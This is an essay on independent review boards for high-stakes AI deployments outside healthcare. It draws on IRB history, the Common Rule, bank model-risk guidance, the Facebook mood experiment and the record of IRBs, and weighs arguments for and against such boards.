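# Independent review boards for high-stakes AI deployments outside healthcare

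## Research review boards and the existing layers of AI risk management

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that decides whether covered research on people may start. Its members include scientists, non-scientists and at least one person from outside the institution. American hospitals and universities have worked under such boards for decades. A deployment review board would similarly decide whether an organisation may go ahead with a use of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a particular system with a particular purpose in a particular setting.

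Independent review boards are proposed for the most consequential AI uses outside healthcare, in policing, welfare, hiring, credit, education, defence and consumer products. In these fields a developer builds the system and a deployer uses it, though one organisation often does both. The people affected may never use the system themselves. Job applicants, for instance, rarely choose the software that ranks them. Institutional review boards (IRBs) were created because a similar arrangement failed in medical research, where the people who ran a study also judged whether it was acceptable.

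### Origins and principles

The Nuremberg trials after the Second World War produced a code for judging the physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, which became the model for many later codes. In the United States, the turning point was a syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the US Public Health Service began the study in 1932 with 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not obtain their informed consent. Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but nobody offered it to the men. The study ran until 1972, when an Associated Press story exposed it and an advisory panel called it "ethically unjustified".

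Congress then passed the National Research Act of 1974, which Fikes links directly to the Tuskegee scandal in *Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment (1932-1972)*. The Act created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. The commission produced the Belmont Report of 1979, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the full text online in *Read the Belmont Report*. The report names three principles and attaches a practical requirement to each.

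Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own choices and protecting those who are less able to. In research, this requires informed consent, so subjects must receive adequate information, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence. Beneficence is an obligation to avoid harm, maximize benefits, and minimize harms, and it leads to a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and it governs the selection of subjects. Tuskegee violated this principle too, because the researchers used poor rural Black men to study a disease that was not confined to them. HHS still treats the three principles as the basis of its regulations.

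In its discussion of justice, the Belmont Report warns that unjust patterns can appear across society even when every investigator and every IRB selects subjects fairly. Hiring software could produce the same result. Its errors may look tolerable at one employer, but if hundreds of employers use the software, they may all reject the same applicants. A review board at any one employer would have trouble seeing this.

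### How an IRB works

The Common Rule, a federal regulation (45 CFR 46, subpart A), sets out procedures for applying the principles. Fifteen other departments and agencies adopted the HHS policy in 1991, and it stayed almost unchanged until a major revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text is in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations under *Protection of Human Subjects*.

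An IRB needs at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include at least one member whose concerns are mainly scientific, one whose concerns are mainly non-scientific, and one with no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. The text does not prohibit one person from filling both the non-scientist's and the outsider's seats. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may supply information about it but take no other part in the review, and invited experts have no vote. A full meeting requires a majority of the members, including a non-scientist, and approval requires a majority of those present. A five-member board can therefore approve a study with three members present and two votes in favor, possibly without the outsider there.

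IRBs review only some projects at a full meeting. Some categories of research are exempt, such as surveys that do not record who answered, though a few exemptions still require a limited IRB review of matters like privacy. Expedited review is for minor changes to approved studies and for listed types of research that pose no more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination. The chair or one or more experienced members can approve these cases or require changes without a meeting, but only the full board can reject them. Research that is neither exempt nor eligible for expedited review also goes to the full board.

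To approve a study, the board must satisfy itself on a fixed set of criteria:

- The design minimises risks, and the risks that remain are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of subjects is equitable.
- Investigators will seek informed consent and document it, except where the rule allows a waiver.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for safety monitoring and protects privacy.
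- Subjects who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children or prisoners, have additional safeguards.

The board can approve a project, require changes as a condition of approval, or refuse. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. At least once a year, it reviews research that went to a full meeting, unless only data analysis or follow-up from ordinary clinical care remains. It can also send someone to observe the research. If investigators don't follow its requirements, or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, it can suspend or end its approval.

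A short provision, section 46.112, makes these powers binding rather than advisory. Officials of the institution may turn down research that the IRB approved, but they may not approve research that the IRB has not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has the same provision in its rules, as the eCFR's *Review by institution* shows. If the board rejects a study that a hospital director wants, the director can argue with the board but cannot overrule it. How well IRBs use this power is a separate question.

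### Why most AI uses fall outside the Common Rule

The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that spends its own money on its own product normally falls outside it. The activity must also count as research, which the eCFR text defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This definition depends on the activity's purpose, not its risk. A lender that lets a new model decide loan applications wants to make loans, and a police force that installs face recognition wants to identify suspects. Neither aims to add to general knowledge, even if the system affects many people and little is known about its errors. A university team that tried the same software on volunteers in a federally funded experiment might well need a board's approval.

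The definition of a human subject further limits which research the Common Rule covers. A human subject is a living person whom an investigator studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or biological samples the investigator uses. Research on private information that identifies nobody is not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*. A developer could therefore train and test a system on such records without involving a human subject as the rule defines one.

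Several of the fields where AI decisions matter most also have their own exclusions. Collecting and analysing information for a criminal justice agency does not count as research if the activity is legally authorised and serves only criminal justice purposes. Authorised operations in support of intelligence, homeland security or defence do not count either. Studies of normal educational practices that are unlikely to impede students' learning are exempt. Federal studies of public benefit programmes, including how people obtain benefits, are also exempt, although the agency must first list them on a public website. A federal agency could probably run a formal trial of an algorithm for processing benefit claims, with real claimants, without needing an IRB's approval.

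Under the rule, even within its remit, an IRB should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as "the possible effects of the research on public policy". These effects are a large part of what a reviewer would want to weigh for an AI system that sets police patrols or benefit payments.

Some of this gap dates back to the 1979 Belmont Report, which separates research from practice. It defines practice as interventions that aim solely at the well-being of an individual patient or client and have a reasonable chance of success. A fraud score for welfare claimants is neither research nor practice in this sense, since the agency is not seeking general knowledge or treating the claimant. In a footnote, the commission that issued the report declined to make policy on social experimentation, whose problems it thought might differ substantially from those of biomedical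 research, and left the matter to a successor body. A board for AI deployments would therefore need its own criteria, even if the definition of research were broadened to cover them.

### What hospitals have done

Hospitals ran into this problem with software that their own staff build for patient care. Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, responded by setting up its Software as a Medical Device Review Board in 2022, as Loufek, Vidal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions*. Most voting members are practising physicians, and the board also draws on expertise in law, engineering, research and business operations. Tools that fall outside the definition of a medical device get a fast-track recommendation, which takes the team a few hours of preparation and regulatory experts about 30 minutes of review. Tools that may come under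 FDA quality rules go through roughly two weeks of exchanges and at least one board meeting. The board works out which regulations apply, assesses the risk of harm and recommends controls, but Loufek and colleagues do not list an IRB's veto among its functions. Patients do not take part directly in these reviews because the products are proprietary and the discussions touch on business risks. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes a separate advisory board through which Mayo hears from patients and community members. The review board gives developers useful expert help, but it is a much weaker independent check than an IRB.

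### What organisations outside healthcare already do

The most general American guide is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. An anonymous summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists its four functions as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For a hiring tool, this would mean putting someone in charge of its risks, recording what the tool is for and whom it affects, testing how often it goes wrong, and deciding which problems to fix first. The framework is voluntary, as the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, so the organisation that wants the tool also judges whether it has done enough. According to the web page for NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a revision is in progress, and the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove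 references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes seem a good reason not to base a whole standard of fairness on the framework.

Much routine AI risk management is done through impact assessments and internal committees. In an impact assessment, the developer or deployer sets out a system's likely effects and its safeguards. The assessment can describe a harm accurately without settling whether anyone should have to bear it. An internal committee, typically of managers and specialists in law, privacy, security and engineering, may then decide whether the project fits company policy. Its members often know where the system fails, but they work for the organisation that wants to launch it.

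Banks have a more formal version of internal review, which their supervisors encouraged. The Federal Reserve issued its guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in April 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and emphasizes tailoring model risk management to each bank's size and risks.

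The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. This would include a statistical credit score but not a simple spreadsheet sum. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models and give more scrutiny to the material ones, where materiality depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on its output. Validation normally comes before first use. Reviewers examine the model's design and assumptions and compare its output with actual outcomes, and monitoring continues afterwards. An urgent business need can justify using a model before validation is complete, with closer controls in the meantime. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing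 in the bank to get changes made.

Effective challenge resembles the work of a review board. But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are losses, errors in financial statements and bad management decisions. Under this definition, wrongly turning down an applicant matters mainly because of what the mistake costs the bank, although separate laws forbid discrimination in lending. A model could be accurate, profitable and well monitored even if no one had asked whether it should be used on applicants at all.

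The 2026 text also has little binding force, because failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are new and changing fast. Banks must rely on their own governance for these systems. The agencies plan to request information on them, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

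### Audits, regulators and the place of a board

An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports findings, but it does not grant permission. Under the bank guidance, internal audit evaluates whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff carry out the policies, generally without repeating the validators' work. Outside auditors may be more independent, but they also need criteria to audit against. The same is true of an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that a government licenses or designates to test AI systems.

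A regulator has public authority to write or enforce rules for many organisations and penalise those that break them, while a board decides whether a single case may proceed. The IRB system combines the two. Federal agencies set the rules, obtain each institution's written assurance of compliance, and receive reports when a board suspends a study, while the IRB decides on the study. An auditor could check whether the IRB kept the required minutes and vote counts.

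| Layer | Question | Who answers it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | What could go wrong, and how will we manage it? | The organisation itself | A voluntary risk process |
| Impact assessment | Whom could this use affect, and how? | Developer or deployer | A document |
| Internal committee | Does this project fit our policies? | Managers and staff specialists | Internal clearance |
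| Bank model validation | Does the model perform as we expect, and where does it fail? | Experts with some independence from the developers | Limits and corrections |
| Audit | Does the system or organisation meet the stated criteria? | Internal or outside auditors | Findings |
| Regulator | Does the organisation comply with the law? | A public authority | Rules, orders and penalties |
| Deployment review board | Should this use go ahead, and on what conditions? | An independent, mixed committee | Approval, conditions or refusal |

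The proposed board would sit above an organisation's internal layers of risk management and decide the cases they cannot settle. Suppose a welfare agency wants software that flags claims for possible fraud. Its analysts can measure how often the software flags honest claimants, the impact assessment can record that those claimants would wait weeks for their money, and an auditor can confirm that the agency followed its own procedures. Even if they all do this well, someone still has to decide whether catching the fraud justifies delaying payments to that many honest people. The agency has an obvious interest in that decision, and the claimants have no say in it.

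The organisation would escalate such a case to the board when it met a written condition, or trigger, while a spam filter would only go through the routine checks. The board would use the test results, the assessment and any audit findings as evidence, and would not need to produce them again. If its decisions were binding, management could still drop a use that the board had approved but could not launch one that it had refused, the same rule that section 46.112 sets for research. If they were advisory, management could override a refusal, and the board's influence would depend on how much doing so damaged the organisation's public reputation.

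## The case for a review board for AI deployments, and the case against

Proposals to put companies' decisions before something like an IRB began with consumer research and became widely known after an experiment at Facebook. For a week in January 2012, the company altered what 689,003 people saw in the News Feed, its ranked stream of friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), a Facebook researcher and two colleagues from Cornell University, wanted to know whether moods spread online without face-to-face contact. Their software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. It then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each post of the targeted kind had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden each time a user viewed the feed. For control groups, the software hid posts at random.

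The effects were tiny. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote very slightly more cheerfully. The objections centred on consent. The researchers had treated each user's agreement to Facebook's Data Use Policy on opening an account as informed consent. Cornell's IRB had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not stop the researchers from using the data, but still thought it "a matter of concern" that users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

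### Calo's boards and Facebook's own

The year before, law professor Calo (2013) had proposed a remedy in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*. He pointed out that academics need a board's approval to experiment on people even when they mean to help them, while a company can run the same experiment on thousands of customers for profit without anyone's approval. Companies also know more than their customers and control the terms of their dealings with them. Banks, for instance, had used software to reorder transactions so that customers paid more in overdraft fees.

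Calo proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Department of Commerce or industry itself commission a counterpart to the Belmont Report on the ethics of consumer research. Each company that studied consumers at scale would then set up a small committee of employees with varied training, which would follow fixed rules. The committee could fast-track projects clearly meant to benefit consumers. It would more closely review projects such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through commercials before they demand a refund.

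Calo did not want to impose full IRB review on companies, which have to move fast and protect trade secrets, and he expected some of them to game the system. But he thought the boards could prevent scandals, make studying consumers for profit more legitimate, and perhaps earn companies a safe harbour (some protection from FTC enforcement). After the Facebook outcry, the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank behind *Beyond the Common Rule*, developed the idea further. Calo commented, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, that Facebook would have "fared better" with set criteria and a record of why it approved the study. That is probably right, but it is a benefit to Facebook, and a committee of employees could have kept excellent records and still approved the same experiment.

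In October 2014, Facebook's chief technology officer responded in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014). He conceded that the company should have considered non-experimental methods and that the study would have benefited from review by a wider and more senior group. From then on, research on particular populations, such as one age group, or on deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would need enhanced review before it began. A panel from the company's own research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would conduct these reviews.

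*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) described a more developed process. A research lead with ethics training looked at every proposal, quickly approved routine ones, such as a change to a button's colour, and sent sensitive ones to a group of five experts. Work began only if the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and that the team had addressed the downsides. This rule is formally stricter than an IRB's simple majority, but MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* reported that all five experts were employees and that senior managers decided which proposals reached them. "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired," said Rey Junco, a professor of education at Iowa State University.

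Later allegations against the company, now called Meta, point to a different weakness. In September 2025 a group of US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about claims from six whistleblowers. According to the letter (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025), Meta's "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. The whistleblowers alleged that company lawyers used review to alter, block or shut down studies of teenagers' safety, and that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting. Meta's position, as quoted in a witness's written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), was that lawyers had long worked with its research teams and that this was not controversial.

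The letter does not connect the protocol with the 2014 panel, and these are still allegations, but they show how review can backfire when it covers research but not products. By the whistleblowers' account, a survey about body image needed clearance, while executives decided to open virtual reality headsets to children aged 10 to 13 before anyone had done meaningful research on the dangers beyond the physical safety of wearing one. If a company reviews only its studies, it can protect itself by learning less. A deployment review board should therefore review the decision to release the headset and treat missing research as a reason to hold it back.

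### Blackman's IRB for AI

Reid Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, applied the idea to AI products in an April 2021 Harvard Business Review article, *If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board*. IEEE, an engineers' association, summarizes the design in *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*. The board would include engineers, product designers, lawyers, security officers, ethicists, specialists in the field where the product will be used, and at least one member with no tie to the company. Teams would consult it before development starts if possible, because changes are cheaper then.

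Blackman's board would include an outsider, unlike Calo's, and could have much more power. A company could give it the final say or allow appeals, but the more authority the board has, the more risk it is likely to prevent. It would also work from precedent. If it turned down a contract with one government because of how that government operates, it would apply the same reasoning to similar governments later. It could also use fictional cases to prepare for situations it had not yet faced.

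The weakness is that the company still decides whether to have a board and how much power to give it. The IEEE summary also assumes that IRBs reduce ethical risk in medicine, which is far from settled. Blackman returned to the subject in the July/August 2022 issue with *Why You Need an AI Ethics Committee*, which Blackman's *Publications* lists as a separate article.

### The two moves of Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas

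In *A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI*, Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas propose using review boards for regulation, not just within companies. Their abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026). They argue that nobody can list all of AI's capabilities and risks in advance, and that medical research solved the same problem in the twentieth century with expert boards that apply broad principles and build on earlier decisions. Such boards could later handle CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that nobody had foreseen when the system began.

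The paper first broadens the Belmont principles, which were written for human subjects, because most of the people an AI system affects are not subjects in that sense. It introduces the "object of research", an odd term, since research ethics exists largely to stop scientists from treating people as objects. The category covers direct users, third parties on whom a system acts, and populations affected by systemic deployments. With police face recognition, the officer is a user, a passer-by whom the software matches to a suspect is a third party, and the residents of a heavily watched neighbourhood are an affected population.

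Beneficence and justice are fairly easy to apply to these groups. A board can count harms to passers-by as well as to officers, and ask whether one neighbourhood bears most of the false matches. Respect for persons is harder to apply, because a neighbourhood cannot give informed consent. Its residents will disagree, and letting each of them veto the system would end nearly every public use of AI. The principle would have to require something weaker, such as notice and a right to challenge a decision.

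The wider definition also removes a limit that keeps many projects out of IRB review. If whole populations count, almost any widely used system qualifies, so a review board would need another way to separate serious cases from trivial ones.

The second move offers a way to do that sorting. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act builds on Europe's product safety law and assigns AI systems to risk tiers. Llopis and his co-authors would keep the tiers but replace the classification written into the law with one built up from expert decisions. Suppose a board assigns a high tier to software that scores job applicants' voices, because applicants cannot see or contest the score. When a call centre wants to score its existing staff in the same way, the board asks whether those reasons still apply. If staff can see and dispute their scores, the board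 might choose a lower tier, and both rulings would guide the next case.

There is a decent case for letting a review board judge which AI uses are high-risk. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) criticises the usual definition of risk, probability times impact, because it copes badly with uncertainty about AI's effects in different contexts. It also argues that sorting systems into risk tiers involves subjective judgement and tends to reflect existing power. A board that works from precedent helps with the uncertainty, since it can revise its view as cases come in. It does little about power, because it moves the judgement from elected legislators to experts whom voters cannot remove. The law also has some flexibility, since Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the list of high-risk uses.

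Relying on precedent also has practical drawbacks. An employer about to buy software wants to know beforehand whether it counts as high-risk. The employer can check a list from the first day, but cannot rely on precedent until there are enough similar cases, and there will be fewest for new technology. Boards also need to record and share their decisions, which IRBs are still working out how to do. The interview *Chat-IRB*, for example, describes a project for a language model that would help with ethics review, partly by checking new decisions against summaries of old ones. Following precedent can also mean repeating bad decisions, and the interviewer asks what happens if the old ones were inconsistent, biased or too cautious.

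The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because gene-editing trials in the United States also need FDA clearance, so the boards don't deserve all the credit. Of the two moves, only the wider protection is essential to a deployment review board. The board could work well from a list of high-risk uses written by a legislature and fill the gaps with its own precedents.

### The argument in four premises

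The case for a board can be put like this:

1. Some AI uses pass every technical and legal check, yet people can still reasonably object to them.
2. The organisation that builds or deploys the system has an interest in the answer.
3. The people affected have no part in the decision.
4. An independent, mixed board would decide these cases better than the organisation alone, by enough to justify its cost.

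Facebook's experiment is good evidence that some permitted uses are still contestable. Verma identified no rule that the company had broken, and the measured effects were very small, yet serious people still thought the experiment was wrong. But many harmful systems fail an ordinary check, or would fail if anyone ran one, and those need testing or law enforcement rather than a board. People also reasonably object to a good deal of advertising, so the case for a board holds only where the possible harm is serious as well as disputed.

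It is hard to prove that the builder's interest affected any one decision, even though the interest itself is easy to establish. *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes filings in which US school districts allege that Meta shut down a 2020 study, Project Mercury, after finding that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to Legal Reader, Meta's spokesman replied that the study was a pilot meant to overcome expectation effects, where people feel better because they expect to, and that it ended because the pilot failed. Both accounts are plausible, and outsiders have no good way to choose between them. When the only judge is the company that profits, even an honest decision looks like concealment. Companies also have an interest in avoiding scandal, as Calo stressed,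 but that restrains them only where they expect the public to find out.

Affected people have more say in some fields than in others. Residents can vote out the council that oversees their police, and a union can bargain over software that monitors its members. Job applicants and welfare claimants usually have nothing comparable, and Facebook's users could hardly leave an experiment they did not know about. Creating a board does not necessarily give these people a say, because the one outsider required by the Common Rule and Blackman's design need not come from the group at risk. A retired judge, for example, may be independent but have no idea what it is like to go three weeks without a benefit payment.

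The argument depends most on its last premise, which has the least direct support. Someone could accept the other premises and still prefer a regulator, a court or an elected council to a review board.

### Objections and replies

A medical trial has a list of participants who can each refuse, but most AI uses have no such list and no way to refuse. Face recognition scans whoever walks past, and a claimant who declines the welfare agency's algorithm may have to give up the benefit. Supporters of review boards can reply that consent is only part of an IRB's job, because boards that waive it must still apply their other criteria, and that this work carries over to AI. But when participants can consent, a board decides only whether researchers may make them an offer. A board that reviews AI without that consent decides on behalf of people who were never asked, and expertise alone does not entitle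 it to do so. It would need members from the affected groups, published reasons and a way for individuals to contest what the system does to them.

AI's harms are also often social. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that IRBs focus on direct effects on subjects and are less concerned with downstream applications. A new board need not adopt the Common Rule's ban on considering long-range policy effects. Only American committees face such a ban, according to Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB*. The same article argues that lifting the ban is unlikely to achieve much, because IRB members get too little training and are poorly equipped to anticipate downstream consequences. It also warns that new bodies bring their own problems, such as poor communication.

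This argument seems right about long-term effects but too pessimistic about short-term ones. A board can find out whether a fraud score will cause honest claimants to miss their rent, but it can't predict how hiring software will affect the labour market over ten years. It should leave that question to a body that can examine every employer.

Speed is a more practical problem. Software teams release changes constantly, but a committee of busy people may meet once a month. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported on internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which human reviewers had mostly done until then. A longer version under the same title from The Public's Radio adds that human review would no longer be the default and that product teams would decide when to ask for it.

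A board can keep up if it reviews each use of a system rather than each version. It approves a purpose, a setting and a range of permitted changes, and reviews the case again only if the deployer goes outside that range. Internal staff handle routine changes, as they did with button colours at Facebook. But this works only if someone other than the product team decides what counts as routine. The objection about speed is also much weaker outside consumer software. A welfare agency may spend a year buying a system, so a few weeks of review would add little to the total time.

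Others would prefer a regulator that approves products before they reach the market, as the FDA does with drugs. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how Congress gave the FDA that power a year after an untested medicine killed patients. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to examine how this approach might apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, Merlin Stein describes scrutiny that increases with a product's risk and novelty, and continuous contact between the developer and the regulator.

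An FDA-style regulator could demand evidence from every developer and keep a product off the whole national market, which no board can do. It is the better tool when a product is dangerous wherever it is used, as with a model that helps people make weapons. But Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the FDA now assesses huge neural networks through procedures designed for catheters and leg braces, resulting in a "leaky system". An FDA for AI also faces political resistance. When comments by the Trump administration official Kevin Hassett seemed to favour the idea, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* called them a shocking reversal of the administration's policy.

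The stronger reply is that approving a product does not settle where to use it. Even if a national agency confirmed that a face recognition product was accurate, a city would still have to decide whether to use it at protests.

Better audits would cost less than a review board and would be enough for many systems. An auditor can check a hiring tool's error rates against a legal limit more reliably than a committee of generalists can. Where no agreed limit exists, a board could set one as a condition of approval.

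Finally, review can delay things that help people. Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues that poor regulation of medical AI is itself hazardous when it delays lifesaving devices, raises costs where a system's variable output harms nobody, or misses dangers that appear only after release. When Facebook set up its panel, a commentator at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) similarly argued that IRBs wrongly block good research as well as approving bad research. The commentator also asked whether Facebook's scientists could appeal, and feared that companies were importing "an unhealthy system".

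Any review board will delay some useful deployments, and the record of institutional review boards gives some reason to worry about delay and inconsistency. A board can limit these problems with deadlines, appeals and small trials that go ahead while it gathers evidence. It should also count delay as a harm. Software that finds people who are missing benefits they are owed does good every week it runs. Like people whom a fraud score might wrongly flag, those waiting for that money are not at the board's meetings to speak for themselves.

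### When a board adds something

Five questions, asked in this order, separate the cases that suit a board from those that suit another tool.

1. **Does anyone know how well the system works in this setting?** If not, test it first. A board cannot weigh error rates that nobody has measured.
2. **Does the law, or an agreed standard, already settle the matter?** If so, the organisation needs a lawyer or an auditor.
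3. **Is the danger much the same wherever the product goes, or does it build up across many deployers?** Then a regulator should handle it, because one board sees only its own cases.
4. **Is there still a serious dispute about who should bear the harm, and do those people lack a say?** This is where a board can add something. If they already have a say, through a union or an elected council, that body may have a better claim to decide.
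5. **Can the board change the outcome, in time and at a cost that fits the stakes?** If management can quietly overrule it, or the system will be live before it meets, the money would do more good in testing.

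## What the record of research review boards shows

American IRBs have been approving and refusing studies for about fifty years, which makes them the longest test of whether an independent board with mixed membership decides better than an organisation on its own. Researchers know a fair amount about how the boards behave, including that they disagree with each other and slow research down, but very little about how much harm the boards prevent.

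### What boards pay attention to

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but were much less thorough about other parts of the Common Rule. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. When researchers had excluded a group of people without explaining why, the panel did not discuss the exclusion in 60% of cases.

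Members may have settled some of these points before the meeting, so their silence during it doesn't prove they neglected them. Still, the pattern is plausible, because improving the wording of a form is easier than judging whether a risk is worth taking, which requires some grasp of the science and a willingness to argue with the person who proposed the study. A board reviewing a welfare agency's fraud score could likewise spend an hour on the letter to claimants and never ask whether the agency should use the score.

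Boards also judge the same study differently. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, reviewed the published evidence and found that boards reviewing identical protocols (written study plans) sometimes demanded different and even competing revisions. Some board decisions were also inconsistent with federal policy guidance. Differences between hospitals' patients may explain some of the variation, but they can hardly explain why boards depart from guidance that applies to all of them.

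The federal government has dealt with this mainly by having one board decide for every institution in a study. Since 2020, most HHS-supported research at more than one institution has had to use a single IRB, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it doesn't make the decision more likely to be right, and it removes the comparison between boards that revealed the disagreement.

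### Delay and cost

A RAND study that GAO cites covered 263 government, hospital and university boards in 2017 and 2018. For research that needed a full meeting, the average time from submission to final approval ranged from about 25 days at government boards to about 44 days at university boards.

GAO found a wider gap in its own interviews. Two independent boards, meaning boards outside any institution that conducts or sponsors research, said their reviews took about three weeks. Two boards inside such institutions said about 18 weeks. Four boards are far too few to generalise from, but the reasons people gave GAO are plausible. University and hospital boards rely largely on unpaid members with other jobs and meet less often, whereas independent boards can pay their members and may meet at least weekly. University boards may also try to improve a study's design when they only need to decide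 whether it will harm anyone. An AI board could therefore work much faster by paying its members and considering only the question it was set up to answer.

Silberman and Kahn concluded that IRB review clearly burdens research, but that the evidence was too limited to estimate how much or to base reforms on. The one exception was research at several sites, where they thought review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. They also noted that nobody was collecting data on the burden nationally.

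### The fake device and the growth of commercial boards

In January 2008, GAO began an undercover test of the system. Its investigators created fictitious companies, used counterfeit documents and invented a medical device, according to GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009). They then sent a protocol to three independent boards. The device had no history and fake specifications, according to Koustas (2009) in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. The investigators had adapted the protocol from a real proposal that had failed to win approval a few years earlier. Two boards rejected the protocol, but the third, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved it unanimously, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*.

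The FDA sent Coast a warning letter that listed five serious violations. Coast stopped approving new studies and enrolling new patients in existing ones, and then announced that it would close. It had about 300 active trials to transfer to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

GAO's investigators also registered a fictitious IRB with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule for research the department funds or conducts. OHRP officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual, lacked the staff to do so, and did not think it worthwhile. The office later added a notice to its website that registration does not indicate competence.

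Two of the three boards did their job, and one approval is weak evidence of how often commercial boards fail. But a sponsor needs only one approval. If applicants can choose their board, those willing to look for the most lenient one have to meet only its standard. Trudo Lemmens, a law professor at the University of Toronto, suggested in *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* that a regulator decide which boards handle which region or type of research. The same problem would arise with AI if developers could shop among review boards or independent verification organisations.

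Commercial review has grown since Coast closed. GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of the clinical research on investigational drugs in FDA data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by slowing work at universities and hospitals. Drug companies were paying for more trials and wanted quick answers. Federal policy also encouraged using a single board and clarified that an institution would not be liable for an outside board's violations.

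Private equity firms then bought independent boards and merged them. By 2021, two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, were reviewing about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, which works out to about 44% of all the research in the data.

Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a protocol, and to approve it quickly, to satisfy a client. When three senators released the report, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) said that a "private equity takeover" had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. As precautions, some independent boards in GAO's sample barred members from owning company shares and kept sales staff out of meetings. Other people GAO interviewed praised the training and resources that investors had paid for.

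University boards also have conflicts of interest, because universities want the grants that research brings in. In a 2015 study that GAO cites, a quarter of academic IRB members who reported conflicts had voted on protocols in which they had a conflict, which the rules forbid.

Inspection results don't show which type of board is better. The FDA reached its most serious finding in 7% of inspections of independent boards between 2010 and 2021, compared with 4% of all inspections. But its restriction and warning letters most often concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures. A board with perfect minutes can still approve a device that doesn't exist, so the quality of a board's records doesn't show how well it protects people.

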